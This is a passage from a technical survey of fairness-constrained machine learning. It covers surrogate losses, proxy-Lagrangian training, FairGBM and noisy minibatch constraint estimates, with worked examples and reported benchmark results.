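The difference in loss between two groups can shrink because the worse-off group improves or because the better-off group gets worse. When Khalili and colleagues tightened the allowed difference from 0.1 to zero, the measured difference fell from 0.111 to 0.034 and the overall loss rose from 0.344 to 0.352. Black people make up 11% of their data. If Black people had the lower loss, these figures imply that their loss rose from about 0.24 to 0.32, while White people's stayed at about 0.36. If Black people had the higher loss, it fell from about 0.44 to 0.38, while White people's rose from about 0.33 to 0.35. Both outcomes satisfy the constraint equally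 well. A cap on each group's loss avoids this problem because raising the better-off group's loss never helps to satisfy it.

### Equal loss in a recent benchmark

Limits on loss differences between groups are still used for neural networks. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, choose them because loss, unlike a counted rate, is continuous. They list versions of equal accuracy, equal opportunity and equalized odds that replace the counted errors with cross-entropy. These versions keep the names of the counted definitions but impose different requirements. If everyone in the two groups of five had label +1, the groups would nearly satisfy the cross-entropy version of equal opportunity even though their true positive rates were 100% and 80%.

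The main experiment uses census data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma to predict whether each earns more than $50,000. The groups are white and non-white, and the model is a small neural network that does not take race as an input. Four algorithms limited the difference in cross-entropy between the groups. The benchmark measures fairness by each group's distance from the average of the two, and the table doubles that distance to give the gap between them. All figures are averages on test data over ten runs.

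| Training method | Gap in acceptance rates | Average gap in true and false positive rates | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.20 | 0.31 | 20.9% |
| Penalty on the accuracy gap | 0.18 | 0.28 | 21.1% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.21 | 0.34 | 21.2% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.17 | 0.25 | 23.9% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.12 | 0.23 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.22 | 22.3% |

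The switching subgradient method alternates between steps that lower the loss and steps that reduce violations of the constraint. Kliachkin and colleagues report that it satisfied the constraint best, yet their table shows slightly larger fairness gaps for it than for training without a constraint. They attribute its poor fairness to favouring the objective over the constraint, but this is hard to reconcile with it satisfying the constraint best. A simpler explanation is that groups can have equal losses but different error and acceptance rates.

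The other three constrained methods reduced both gaps but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The augmented Lagrangian had the smallest gap in acceptance rates, but among people who received the same decision, the share with a positive label differed between the groups by an average of 0.44, compared with 0.12 without a constraint.

### The log-sigmoid in place of the indicator

The log-sigmoid of a score t is

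−log σ(−t) = ln(1 + e^t).

This is the cross-entropy that a person with score t would have if their label were −1. It is close to zero for low scores and close to t for high ones, so it behaves like a smooth version of max(0, t) and has no upper limit.

In the ten-person example, group A's average surrogate value is 1.85, mostly because of the score of 8, and group B's is 1.39. The log-sigmoid gap (B minus A) is therefore −0.46, while the true gap is +0.60. A penalty on the size of the surrogate gap would raise B's scores or lower A's, which is the wrong direction. Lowering all of A's scores by 1.41 would close the surrogate gap, but it would also move A's four rejected people from −1 to −2.41, further from acceptance.

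Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, avoid this mistake by fixing the direction from the true count. They first train without a constraint and see which group the decisions favour. They then minimize

average cross-entropy + λ × (favoured group's surrogate average − other group's surrogate average),

and try larger values of λ until the true gap is small enough. The surrogate gap may become as negative as necessary. For the ten people, this penalty would lower B's scores and raise A's, even though the surrogate gap is already −0.46. Another remedy, used by the boosting method FairGBM, is to keep a cross-entropy proxy in the gradient and update the multipliers from true counts.

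Even with the direction fixed, the penalty pushes up the score of A's already accepted member more than the scores of the four members the classifier rejects. The slope of the log-sigmoid at score t is σ(t), which is 1.00 for the accepted member, at 8, and 0.27 for each rejected member, at −1.

### The log-sigmoid as reweighting

A constraint on false positive rates covers only people with label −1, whose log-sigmoid is exactly their cross-entropy, so the penalty only changes the weights in the training loss. People with label +1 keep a weight of 1. Among people with label −1, members of the favoured group, B, get 1 + λ/p_B and members of the other group, A, get 1 − λ/p_A, where p_B and p_A are the shares of the whole dataset that are label −1 members of B and A. If both shares are 30% and λ is 0.15, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so wrongly accepting someone in B counts three times as much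 as wrongly accepting someone in A.

Demographic parity covers both labels, so Bendekgey and Sudderth use log σ(t) for people with label +1 and −log σ(−t) for those with label −1. With p_A and p_B now the groups' shares of the dataset, the weights become:

| Label | Weight in group A | Weight in group B |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 + λ/p_A | 1 − λ/p_B |
| −1 | 1 − λ/p_A | 1 + λ/p_B |

With two equal groups and λ = 0.1, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8, as in the example of the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues. The methods differ once a weight would become negative. The reduction flips the label, but the log-sigmoid method keeps the negative weight, so the loss falls as the model's prediction for that person gets worse. As long as λ is no larger than the smaller group's share, all the weights are non-negative and logistic regression remains convex.

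An older scheme by Kamiran and Calders chooses weights before training so that group and label are independent in the weighted data. In experiments by Bendekgey and Sudderth, it often reduced the gap only slightly. They say this is because the right weights depend on the trained model's decisions, so a developer has to search for them during training.

### Objectives without a minimum

If a surrogate has no lower limit on its gap, a large λ can leave the objective without a minimum. Consider the linear surrogate and a yes-or-no feature, such as having a certain occupation. Suppose that 6% of B and 1% of A have this feature, and that 1% of all people have both the feature and a positive label. Once the feature's weight is very negative, lowering it by another 1 has two effects:

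- The average cross-entropy rises by about 0.01, because the loss of each person with the feature and a positive label rises by 1.
- The linear gap falls by 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, so the penalty falls by 0.05 × λ.

If λ is above 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, each further reduction lowers the objective regardless of other people's predictions, and training can continue towards minus infinity. Bendekgey and Sudderth prove this for any non-negative feature whose average differs between the groups. Each such feature has its own critical value of λ, and the smallest one applies to the whole model.

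They call the result degeneracy. On Adult, they calculate a critical value of about 0.066, caused by a feature for work in protective services. Above that value, the feature's weight diverged and the probabilities became very poor. This barely affected accuracy because only 4% of people had the feature. Regularization keeps the weight finite, but the weight can still grow large enough to do harm.

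Neural networks make this more likely because they learn their own features and can create one with a very low critical value. The log-sigmoid offers some protection because it flattens out for low scores. For a constraint on false positive rates, its critical value is never below the share of all people who belong to the disfavoured group and have label −1, whatever features the network learns, whereas the linear surrogate has no such minimum.

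Degeneracy also weakens the case for SearchFair, which needs two values of λ at which the true gap has opposite signs. Bendekgey and Sudderth point out that the objective may lose its minimum before the gap changes sign, in which case there is no root to find.

A small λ can also cause trouble if the data contain an outlier. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained an unconstrained logistic regression on a synthetic dataset with two features, and it reached 89% accuracy with a true gap of 0.33. With λ chosen to reduce the gap to 0.03, the linear surrogate reached 74% accuracy. They then added one person from the disfavoured group with both features equal to 1,000 and a positive label. The unconstrained model already classified this person correctly and did not change, but accuracy with the linear surrogate fell to 53% at the same true gap. A small change in the weights moved the outlier's score so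 far that the penalty outweighed the predictive loss.

### The largest usable multiplier

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, examine the same problem person by person. They add λ times the covariance between group and score to the average cross-entropy. Let η be the probability that someone with given features has a positive label, and let q be the probability that they belong to B. The penalty has the same effect on their best score as replacing η with

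S = η − λ × (q − B's share of the population).

The best score t satisfies σ(t) = S, so it exists only if S is between 0 and 1. With equal groups, the classifier accepts someone with η = 0.6 and q = 0.7 at λ = 0.4, where S is 0.52, but rejects them at λ = 0.6, where S is 0.48. For someone with η = 0.05 and the same q, S is negative when λ exceeds 0.25, so no finite score is low enough. People whose labels are nearly certain can therefore determine the largest usable λ for everyone.

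Song and colleagues prove that, below that value, the linear surrogate gives the best possible decisions for a counted objective with the same λ, namely half the error rate plus λ times the covariance between group and decision. The proof assumes access to the whole population and a model that can give any score to any combination of features. It applies to the multiplier, not to a limit on the surrogate gap.

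If imperfect training leaves the surrogate objective within s of its minimum, the counted objective is within √(s/2) of its own minimum. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 in the counted objective, this bound therefore requires a gap of at most 0.005 in the surrogate objective.

In a simulation with groups of almost equal size, the largest usable λ was 1.18, or about 0.30 in the notation of Bendekgey and Sudderth, who multiply λ by the linear gap instead of the covariance. The excess in the counted objective stayed small below this limit and rose steeply above it. Song and colleagues had to restrict both features to values between −6 and 6, because with unbounded features the largest usable λ would have been zero. The limit comes from combining a linear penalty with cross-entropy, which grows only linearly as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. Exponential loss grows faster than the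 penalty, so λ had no limit in their second simulation.

### Upper bounds from sums

Bendekgey and Sudderth propose a second use of the log-sigmoid that cannot degenerate. Like Wu and colleagues with the hinge, they write the true gap as B's acceptance rate plus A's rejection rate, minus 1. They then replace both indicators with the log-sigmoid divided by ln 2, which is never below the indicator:

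true gap ≤ (1/ln 2) × [mean over B of ln(1 + e^f(x)) + mean over A of ln(1 + e^(−f(x)))] − 1.

Neither average can be negative, so the penalty cannot fall without limit. The sum is also convex for a linear model. In the ten-person example, A's score of 8 now contributes almost nothing, and the penalty acts almost entirely to raise the scores of the four rejected people in A. With this surrogate, the outlier in the synthetic dataset did not change the decision boundary.

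The bound is loose. For the ten people it is 2.52, although no gap can exceed 1. A limit of 0.10 on the bound would guarantee a true gap of at most 0.10, but it would exclude many fair classifiers. The expression in square brackets is the sum of the two groups' cross-entropies for a model that uses the score to predict membership in A. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, this sum is at least 2 ln 2 and the bound is at least 1, even though the true gap is zero. For the bound to reach 0.10, the average of the two cross-entropies must fall to 0.38. This requires A's scores to be clearly higher than B's, which is possible only if the features contain a lot of information about group membership.

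Bendekgey and Sudderth acknowledge that models that are not expressive enough may be unable to meet the limit. In practice, they search for a λ at which the true gap is acceptable instead of setting the limit. With this approach, the sum's main practical advantage is its stability.

They also consider the ordinary sigmoid. It is flat at both ends, so its gap cannot run off to minus infinity, and it gives the same penalty whether the developer uses a difference or a sum. Because 2σ(t) is never below the indicator, it also provides a bound:

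true gap ≤ 1 + 2 × (surrogate gap).

With this bound, guaranteeing a true gap of at most 0.10 requires a surrogate gap of −0.45.

### Experiments on images and text

Bendekgey and Sudderth compared the surrogates using logistic regression on Adult and COMPAS, and neural networks on three larger tasks. They describe their study as the first to compare general-purpose fairness surrogates on deep networks for images and text. The groups in all three larger tasks were men and women, and no model received group membership as an input.

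| Dataset | What the model predicts | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | whether a celebrity is smiling | image network trained from random weights | 162,770 training images |
| Faces of the World | whether a person is smiling | the same network, trained on CelebA first | 6,171 training images |
| Yelp | whether a review gives at least four stars | BERT, a pre-trained language model | 337,723 reviews |

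For Yelp, gender was inferred from reviewers' first names. Reviews without a clear gender counted towards the predictive loss but not the fairness penalty. During training, each person's penalty was divided by their group's share of the whole dataset, not of the current batch, so each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the full penalty's gradient even if it contains few members of one group.

On Adult and COMPAS, the new surrogates performed about as well as existing methods. The difference was clearest on CelebA, where the linear surrogate degenerated almost immediately and its average log-likelihood was 1,000 times worse than that of the alternatives. The problem was milder on Faces of the World and Yelp. Bendekgey and Sudderth suggest that starting from a pre-trained network makes it harder to ignore the predictive loss during training.

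The log-sigmoid difference performed well throughout these tests and never degenerated, although it can in theory. Its non-smooth counterpart, max(0, t), did degenerate. In the supplement's experiments on Adult and COMPAS, piecewise linear surrogates also took about ten times as long to converge as smooth ones.

The safer surrogates also had drawbacks. The log-sigmoid sum gave worse probabilities, perhaps because it keeps increasing the penalty as a confident score becomes more confident, even though the decision stays the same. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the large datasets, which the researchers attribute to local optima.

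They also ran SearchFair on Faces of the World. SearchFair used kernel models on raw pixels to keep the objective convex, and it was much less accurate than the neural network. It reached a gap of zero on the training images but not on the test images.

These results come from a single split into training and test data because training the networks took so much computing time. The CelebA experiments alone took 240 GPU hours, with 21 values of λ for each surrogate. The Yelp results provide little evidence about large reductions in unfairness, since nearly all the gaps in that test were below 0.04. The evidence against the linear surrogate is much stronger than the evidence for any one replacement. Yao and colleagues include the log-sigmoid in a later comparison.

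## Enforcing the constraint with surrogates and true counts

Training with a Lagrangian updates both the model's parameters and the multipliers that weight the constraints. Only the parameter update needs a surrogate, because the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to a multiplier is the constraint violation, which a program can count. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) built a training method on this observation in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, where they call a surrogate used only in the parameter update a proxy constraint.

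### The proxy-Lagrangian

Write g₀(θ) for the average loss and gᵢ(θ) for the counted amount by which the model exceeds limit i, which is negative when there is room to spare. The proxy g̃ᵢ(θ) is a smoother function that is never below gᵢ(θ). With m limits, training keeps m + 1 non-negative weights, w₀ to w_m, that add up to 1. The model's update lowers

w₀ × g₀(θ) + w₁ × g̃₁(θ) + … + w_m × g̃_m(θ),

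and the update of the weights raises

w₁ × g₁(θ) + … + w_m × g_m(θ).

The ratio wᵢ/w₀ acts as an ordinary multiplier. Moving weight from the loss to a limit raises the second function if the model breaks that limit. If the model meets every limit with room to spare, the second function is highest when all the weight is on the loss.

The algorithm stores a square table M with m + 1 rows and columns and repeats the following steps:

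1. Start with every entry of M equal to 1/(m + 1).
2. Find the weights w that M leaves unchanged, so that M × w = w.
3. Take a gradient step on θ to lower the first function.
4. Count the decisions of the model from the start of the round. Multiply the entry of M in row i and column j by exp(η × gᵢ × wⱼ), where η is a step size. Leave the row for the loss as it is.
5. Rescale each column of M to add up to 1, save a copy of the model, and return to step 2.

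A simpler version keeps ordinary multipliers and replaces the table with the update λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η × gᵢ). Cotter and colleagues tested both versions. In their 2018 preprint, the caption for the simpler algorithm mistakenly assigns the counts to the model and the proxies to the multipliers, which would leave the model without a usable gradient. They describe the roles correctly in their advice to practitioners.

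### Five rounds with ten people

In the example with ten people, the acceptance rates are 20% in group A and 80% in group B, and the constraint is that B's rate can exceed A's by at most 0.10. Every label matches the current decision, the loss is cross-entropy, and the developer trains only an offset for group A. The proxy is the convex hinge bound from Wu and colleagues minus 0.10, and it starts at 2.50. Both step sizes are 1. Because there is one limit, there are two weights, which both start at one half.

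Raising the offset slightly raises the average loss at a rate of 0.108, because four people with label −1 move closer to acceptance. It lowers the hinge bound at a rate of 0.8, because it moves four of A's five members in the right direction. The weighted sum therefore changes at a rate of

0.5 × 0.108 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.346,

and the offset rises by 0.346. The counted violation is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, so step 4 multiplies the constraint's row of M by exp(0.50 × 0.5) = 1.284. After rescaling, the weights are 0.438 on the loss and 0.562 on the constraint.

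| Round | Score of A's four lower members | Weight on the constraint | Counted violation | Hinge violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | −0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 2.22 |
| 3 | −0.26 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.69 | −0.30 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.30 | 1.18 |

By round 4 the classifier accepts everyone in A. The counted violation is negative, so the weight on the constraint falls in round 5. The hinge violation is still 1.56. A method that used the hinge for both updates would keep raising the weight, even though the model no longer breaks the limit.

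Training would not settle if there were also a limit on how far A's rate could exceed B's. A's rate now exceeds B's by 0.20, so a third weight would grow and eventually push A's scores down again. No offset for A brings the gap within 0.10 of zero, so every model produced during training would break one of the two limits.

### Mixing models

Choosing at random between two of these models can satisfy both limits. If the lender uses the round-4 model for each applicant with probability p and the original model otherwise, the expected gap is 0.60 − 0.80 × p, which is within 0.10 of zero when p is between 0.625 and 0.875. The original model makes no mistakes and the round-4 model is wrong on four applicants in ten, so the most accurate choice within that range is p = 0.625, with an expected error rate of 25%.

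The same difficulty can arise without any counting. *Two-Player Games* gives an example with two parameters restricted to a rectangle, a strictly concave loss, and three linear constraints that allow only a triangle inside the rectangle. For any fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is lowest at a corner of the rectangle, and every corner violates a constraint. So no single model can be in equilibrium with a set of multipliers, but a probability distribution over models can.

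Training for T rounds gives T saved models, too many to use. Cotter and colleagues reduce the number with a linear program. A developer computes the loss and the counted violations of each saved model, then assigns the models probabilities that minimize the average loss while keeping the average violations within a tolerance. The solution needs at most one more model than the number of binding limits, so at most m + 1. In the ten-person example, only the limit on B's advantage binds, so two models are enough.

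Cotter and colleagues note that even a small mixture takes more memory than a single model, is harder to test and debug, and can feel less fair because its decisions depend on chance.

### The guarantee

The theorem covers a mixture that draws the model from each round with probability proportional to w₀ in that round. Models from rounds in which the limits had most of the weight therefore count for less. If w̄₀ is the average of w₀ over all rounds, the mixture satisfies

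average counted violation of each limit ≤ ε_w / w̄₀

average loss ≤ loss of the best model that meets every proxy constraint + (ε_θ + ε_w) / w̄₀.

The two errors measure how much better each update could have done in hindsight. For the model, ε_θ is the improvement from using the best single model in every round. For the weights, ε_w is the swap regret, which is the improvement from the best rule of the form "whenever there was weight on this item, put it on that one instead". The table M is meant to keep the swap regret small.

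The proof of the first line uses the rule that moves all the weight on the loss to limit i. In each round, this rule would have raised the second function by w₀ × gᵢ(θ). By definition, the average of these gains is at most ε_w, and dividing by w̄₀ gives the result. This argument does not use the proxies, so the bound on real decisions holds even if a proxy is crude. The second line does require that the proxies never be below the true violations, and its comparison covers only models that satisfy the proxy limits.

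For demographic parity, the hinge bounds on the gap in the two directions always add up to at least 2, as do the two limits proposed by Wu and colleagues, so no model can bring both down to 0.10. The bound on the loss then guarantees nothing. The first line is also less secure, because the theorem guarantees a reasonable value of w̄₀ only if some model meets the proxy constraints by some margin. A developer can still calculate w̄₀ after training, and the first line's bound is useful if w̄₀ is not too small.

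The bound also shrinks slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. With two limits and violations of at most 1.1 in size, it takes about 160,000 rounds by the formula to bring ε_w down to 0.01. If w̄₀ is one half, the average violation can still be as high as 0.02.

These figures assume that each round finds nearly the best model for the current weights. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness, Recall, Churn* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), the journal version, states this condition in its abstract as "access to an optimization oracle". Gradient steps are enough to find such a model if the loss and the proxies are convex, even though the counted constraints are not. For neural networks, developers use gradient steps without this guarantee.

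The simpler version with ordinary multipliers does not have this theorem, but its update rule implies a useful bound. Each round raises λᵢ by at least η × gᵢ, so a multiplier that starts at zero ends at no less than η times the sum of all the violations. Hence

average counted violation over T rounds ≤ final λᵢ / (η × T).

With η = 0.01, 1,000 rounds and a final multiplier of 0.5, the average violation is at most 0.05. This bound applies to an equal mixture of all the models and holds for any proxy, but it does not limit the multiplier or the loss.

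### Experiments with twelve variants

The first test used a linear model on Adult, with four constraints requiring the true positive rates of men, women, Black people and white people to be at least 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the test error was 14.2%, and the ratio of Black people's true positive rate to the overall rate was 82%. Using the hinge in both updates raised the error to 15.5% and the ratio to 111%, well above the required 95%. Using true counts to update the weights gave an error of 14.2% and a ratio of 94.9%. The ratio for women was 94.4%, so this model narrowly missed two constraints on test data after meeting all four on training data.

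Cotter and colleagues then compared twelve variants on seven datasets, four of them from Google. The variants combined three ways of updating the weights with four ways of choosing the final model.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | whether a client will take up the product | acceptance rate in each of five age groups at most 2 points above the overall rate |
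| Adult | whether income exceeds $50,000 | true positive rate in each of four groups at least 95% of the overall rate |
| COMPAS | whether a defendant will reoffend | true positive rate in each of four groups at most 5 points above the overall rate |
| Business Entity | whether two descriptions refer to the same business | true positive rate of 95% in 18 groups, and similar accuracy for chains and other businesses |
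| Thresholding | whether a search result is worth showing | accuracy of 67% on examples labelled by experts |
| Map Intent | whether a search calls for a map | accuracy in each of ten regions no worse than the old model's |
| Filtering | whether to discard a search result | at most 5% of the old model's correct decisions lost in each of ten regions |

The next table gives results on the training data for the mixtures chosen by the linear program. Each pair shows the error rate and then the largest violation.

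| Dataset | No limits | Hinge for both updates | True counts with table M | True counts with ordinary multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 9.5% / 0.020 | 9.6% / 0 | 9.4% / 0 | 9.5% / 0 |
| Adult | 14.2% / 0.080 | 14.3% / 0 | 14.3% / 0.018 | 14.2% / 0 |
| COMPAS | 30.6% / 0.115 | 37.1% / 0 | 31.3% / 0.000 | 31.5% / 0 |
| Business Entity | 12.2% / 0.173 | 24.1% / 0 | 17.5% / 0 | 18.9% / 0 |
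| Thresholding | 36.0% / 0.032 | 36.0% / 0 | 35.7% / −0.003 | 36.1% / −0.001 |
| Map Intent | 30.9% / 0.019 | 31.3% / 0.018 | 29.5% / 0.000 | 30.7% / 0.009 |
| Filtering | 27.5% / 0.316 | 33.6% / 0 | 32.3% / 0 | 32.3% / 0 |

True counts helped most on COMPAS and Business Entity, where the hinge's error was about six percentage points higher at the same training violation. On Bank Marketing, Adult and Thresholding, the differences were a few tenths of a point or less, and the tables don't show how much results vary between runs. On Thresholding, true counts with ordinary multipliers had slightly higher training error than the hinge, 36.05% against 36.01%, although Cotter and colleagues write that their error was lower in all seven experiments.

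The advantage of true counts is less clear on test data. In Business Entity, true counts with the table M had a lower test error than the hinge mixture (19.8% versus 25.4%) but a higher maximum violation (0.090 versus 0.028). Cotter and colleagues attribute the large test violations in this experiment to limits on countries with few examples. On COMPAS and Map Intent, true counts gave both a lower test error and a smaller test violation than the hinge. Cotter and colleagues call the evidence for better solutions in practice inconclusive in one passage, but in their conclusions they list the general benefit of true counts as the clearest finding.

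The table M had little advantage over ordinary multipliers, which usually gave slightly smaller test violations and slightly higher test errors. The main exception was Map Intent, where the table M did better on both.

### Choosing the final model

The researchers tried four choices for the final model: an equal mixture of all the saved models, the mixture from the linear program, the last model, and the best single model. To find the best single model, they ranked the saved models separately by error and by largest constraint violation, then chose the one whose worse rank was best. The equal mixture often did badly because it included poor models from early in training.

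Using the last model is risky because training can swing between accurate models and fair ones. On COMPAS, the last model trained with the hinge loss for both updates had a fairness violation of 0.128 on the training data, higher than the unconstrained model's 0.115. On Bank Marketing, the last hinge model rejected everyone.

The best single model often performed as well as a mixture. On COMPAS, with true counts and ordinary multipliers, it had a test error of 31.0% and met every limit with a margin, while the unconstrained model had an error of 31.1% and a violation of 0.108. Cotter and colleagues recommend using a single model with true counts and ordinary multipliers as the easier of two options for practitioners. The other option is the table M with the linear program. The easier option requires saving candidate models during training but deploying only one.

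They also warn that the wording of a limit can create a loophole. Suppose a developer allows each group's false positive rate to be at most 125% of the overall rate. A group's rate can then reach 5% when the overall rate is 4%, and 25% when the overall rate is 20%. Training can therefore loosen the limit by raising the overall false positive rate. Allowing each group a fixed number of percentage points above the overall rate avoids this.

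### Cross-entropy proxies in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds a classifier from many small decision trees, each of which corrects the scores produced by the earlier ones. To fit the next tree, the method needs only the derivative of the objective with respect to each person's score. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, use this to add fairness limits to LightGBM, a widely used boosting program. In each round, FairGBM does the following:

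1. Compute the derivative of the loss plus the weighted proxies for every person's score.
2. Fit a small tree to the negative of these derivatives and add a fraction of its output to the scores.
3. Count the real errors in each group and raise or lower the multipliers accordingly.

For equal opportunity, the proxy for a missed positive case is ln(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the score. Its slope is σ(t) − 1, which is −0.73 at a score of −1 and about −0.0003 at a score of 8. Training therefore raises scores mainly for positive cases that the classifier rejects. In the group with fewer misses, however, the proxy has a minus sign, so training lowers the scores of positive cases, and lowers the lowest scores most. FairGBM can thus close a gap partly by making the better-off group worse off, as a limit on loss differences can.

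Cruz and colleagues state that their method converges to a nearly fair and nearly optimal randomized classifier, citing the theory behind the proxy-Lagrangian. That theory does not fully apply, because FairGBM uses ordinary multipliers, for which Cotter and colleagues have no guarantee, and its proxies are not upper bounds on the violation. At a score of zero, ln(1 + e^(−t)) is only 0.69, which is less than 1, and even a true bound on each group's error rate would not bound the difference between the two rates. The counts in step 3 still correct the multipliers, so the method may still work in practice despite these gaps in the theory.

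With boosting, the randomized version takes little extra storage. The model from round t consists of the first t trees, so the final model contains all the earlier ones. A developer can draw t at random for each applicant and use only the first t trees. In practice, the final model alone often performs about as well.

The main experiment used ACSIncome, a dataset of 1.6 million people based on a US census survey, with limits on the difference between men's and women's false negative rates. The table gives test results for models chosen with a weight of 0.75 on accuracy and 0.25 on fairness. A fairness score of 100% means the rates are equal. The training time is the total for 100 models.

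| Method | Fairness | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM without limits | 74.6% | 81.1% | 4.6 hours |
| FairGBM | 99.3% | 81.7% | 9.9 hours |
| Reduction by Agarwal and colleagues, randomized | 93.8% | 81.6% | 99.4 hours |
| Reduction by Agarwal and colleagues, grid search | 65.8% | 81.8% | 43.8 hours |

A second test used more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, 1% of them fraudulent. The bank allowed the model to block at most 5% of honest applicants, and the fairness limit restricted how much this share could differ between age groups. FairGBM caught 65.9% of the fraud at 87.5% fairness. LightGBM without the fairness limit caught 61.1% at 66.6% fairness. The grid search reached 98.4% fairness but caught only 23.7% of the fraud. The researchers left out the randomized reduction because it returns only yes or no, so they could not set a threshold that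 met the 5% rule.

### Loss gaps as proxies in pruned networks

Cross-entropy can also serve as a proxy when a developer prunes a neural network, which means deleting many of its weights to make it smaller and faster. Pruning may reduce accuracy more in one group than in others. The developer can limit this by capping how far a group's drop in accuracy exceeds the overall drop.

Suppose pruning lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 88% and one group's accuracy from 85% to 78%. The group loses 7 points and the population loses 2, so the group's excess loss is 5 points. If the cap on excess loss is 2 points, the violation computed from true counts is 3 points, or 0.03. Because accuracy is based on a count of correct predictions, updating the model requires a differentiable proxy. A natural choice is the amount by which the rise in the group's cross-entropy exceeds the rise in the population's.

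Using this loss gap to set the multiplier as well would be unsafe. If the pruned network becomes more confident about the group members it still classifies correctly, the group's average cross-entropy may rise no more than everyone else's. A multiplier that starts at zero and follows the loss gap would then stay at zero, whereas one that follows the counted violation of 0.03 would grow until the group's accuracy improved or training failed to find a model that improved it.

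### Small groups in small batches

So far, every count has covered the whole training set, but neural networks usually train on small random batches, and a batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gap. Suppose a classifier accepts 30% of each of two groups, so the true gap is zero. The table shows what a developer would measure in batches of different composition.

| People from each group in the batch | Typical random error in the gap | Average absolute gap |
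|---|---|---|
| 5 and 95 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The signed gap is right on average in every row because positive and negative errors cancel. Taking the absolute value removes the signs, so the errors no longer cancel. In batches with five people from the smaller group, a perfectly fair classifier has an average measured absolute gap of 0.17, which would exceed a limit of 0.10.

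A penalty on the absolute batch gap therefore still affects a model that is already fair. When the true gap is zero, the average penalty is roughly proportional to how much the surrogate values vary between people. Training can reduce this penalty by giving everyone similar surrogate values, which makes the classifier less decisive without making it fairer.

A Lagrangian avoids the absolute value by limiting the gap separately in each direction. Both limits are linear in the signed gap, so for fixed multipliers their batch estimates are correct on average. The multipliers also smooth out noise because they add up the results of many batches. If each batch has 5 people from one group and 95 from the other, averaging the gap over 100 batches reduces its typical error from 0.21 to 0.02. Some bias remains when a multiplier is close to zero, because the update sets negative values to zero but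 keeps positive ones. A smaller step size reduces this bias.

Drawing a fixed number of people from each group also avoids batches that leave one group out. If Bank Marketing is divided into clients aged 25 to 60 and all others, the first group is about 20 times as large as the second, and about a fifth of random batches of 32 people would contain nobody from the smaller group. Recording that group's acceptance rate as zero in those batches would bias the estimated gap. With fixed numbers, every batch gives an unbiased estimate of the signed gap. When the groups' scores vary equally, equal numbers make that estimate as precise as possible. Kliachkin and colleagues draw equal numbers from each group to estimate their constraints. The loss needs a separate random sample or appropriate weights, because equal numbers would otherwise give the smaller group more influence over it than its share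 of the data.

Comparing each group with the whole population also reduces noise when there are several small groups. With acceptance rates of 30%, the gap between two groups of five people has a typical error of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the gap between five people and 95 others. Cotter and colleagues also prefer constraints that involve larger sets of people, because small sets make overfitting and degenerate solutions more likely.

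### Algorithms for noisy constraints

Algorithms that use the gap nonlinearly need special sampling to avoid bias. For example, an augmented Lagrangian adds the squared violation to the usual terms, which steadies training. But squaring a noisy gap biases the estimate upward, as taking its absolute value does. If the true gap is zero and the typical error is 0.21, the average square is 0.044 instead of zero.

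The gradient of the squared term is, up to a constant, the violation times the gradient of the violation. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian in the benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues estimates these two factors from independent samples, so the expected product of the estimates equals the product of their expected values. The method also adds a term that keeps the parameters close to a running average of their earlier values.

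Stochastic Ghost, another algorithm in the benchmark, solves a small optimization problem in each round to find a direction that lowers the loss and reduces the violations. The solution depends on the batch in a complicated way, so solutions from small batches can be wrong on average. The algorithm corrects for this by choosing the batch size at random:

1. Draw a random whole number N, with large values increasingly unlikely, and then a batch of 2^(N+1) cases.
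2. Solve the problem on the whole batch and on each half, and subtract the average of the two half-batch solutions from the whole-batch solution.
3. Divide the result by the probability of drawing that N, and add the solution from a separate single case.

Each difference measures how the average solution changes when the batch doubles. Averaged over all values of N, the differences add up to the full change from a single case to an unlimited sample, which removes the bias. However, the method occasionally needs a very large batch, and its results vary a lot between rounds. In the benchmark's Oklahoma income test, Stochastic Ghost's losses and constraint values varied more than those of the two augmented Lagrangian methods.

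The switching subgradient method estimates the constraint violation from a batch, then takes a step to reduce the violation if the estimate exceeds a tolerance, or to reduce the loss otherwise. Noise in the estimate can lead to the wrong step, especially when the violation is close to the tolerance.

Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the convergence proofs for these and other recent algorithms and found none that covers fairness-constrained neural networks. Most assume that the constraints can be computed exactly, without sampling. The proof for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian allows sampling but assumes linear constraints, so it doesn't apply to the benchmark.

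Their second experiment predicted income in Virginia, with five groups defined by marital status. Each group's average cross-entropy had to stay close to the average over the five groups. Training without a constraint broke the limits for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Training with a penalty met every limit on the training data but eventually broke the one for divorced people on the test data. Stochastic Ghost, the switching method and the smoothed augmented Lagrangian lowered the loss while staying within the limits, and overall performed about as well as the penalty. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian was the least sensitive to its settings.

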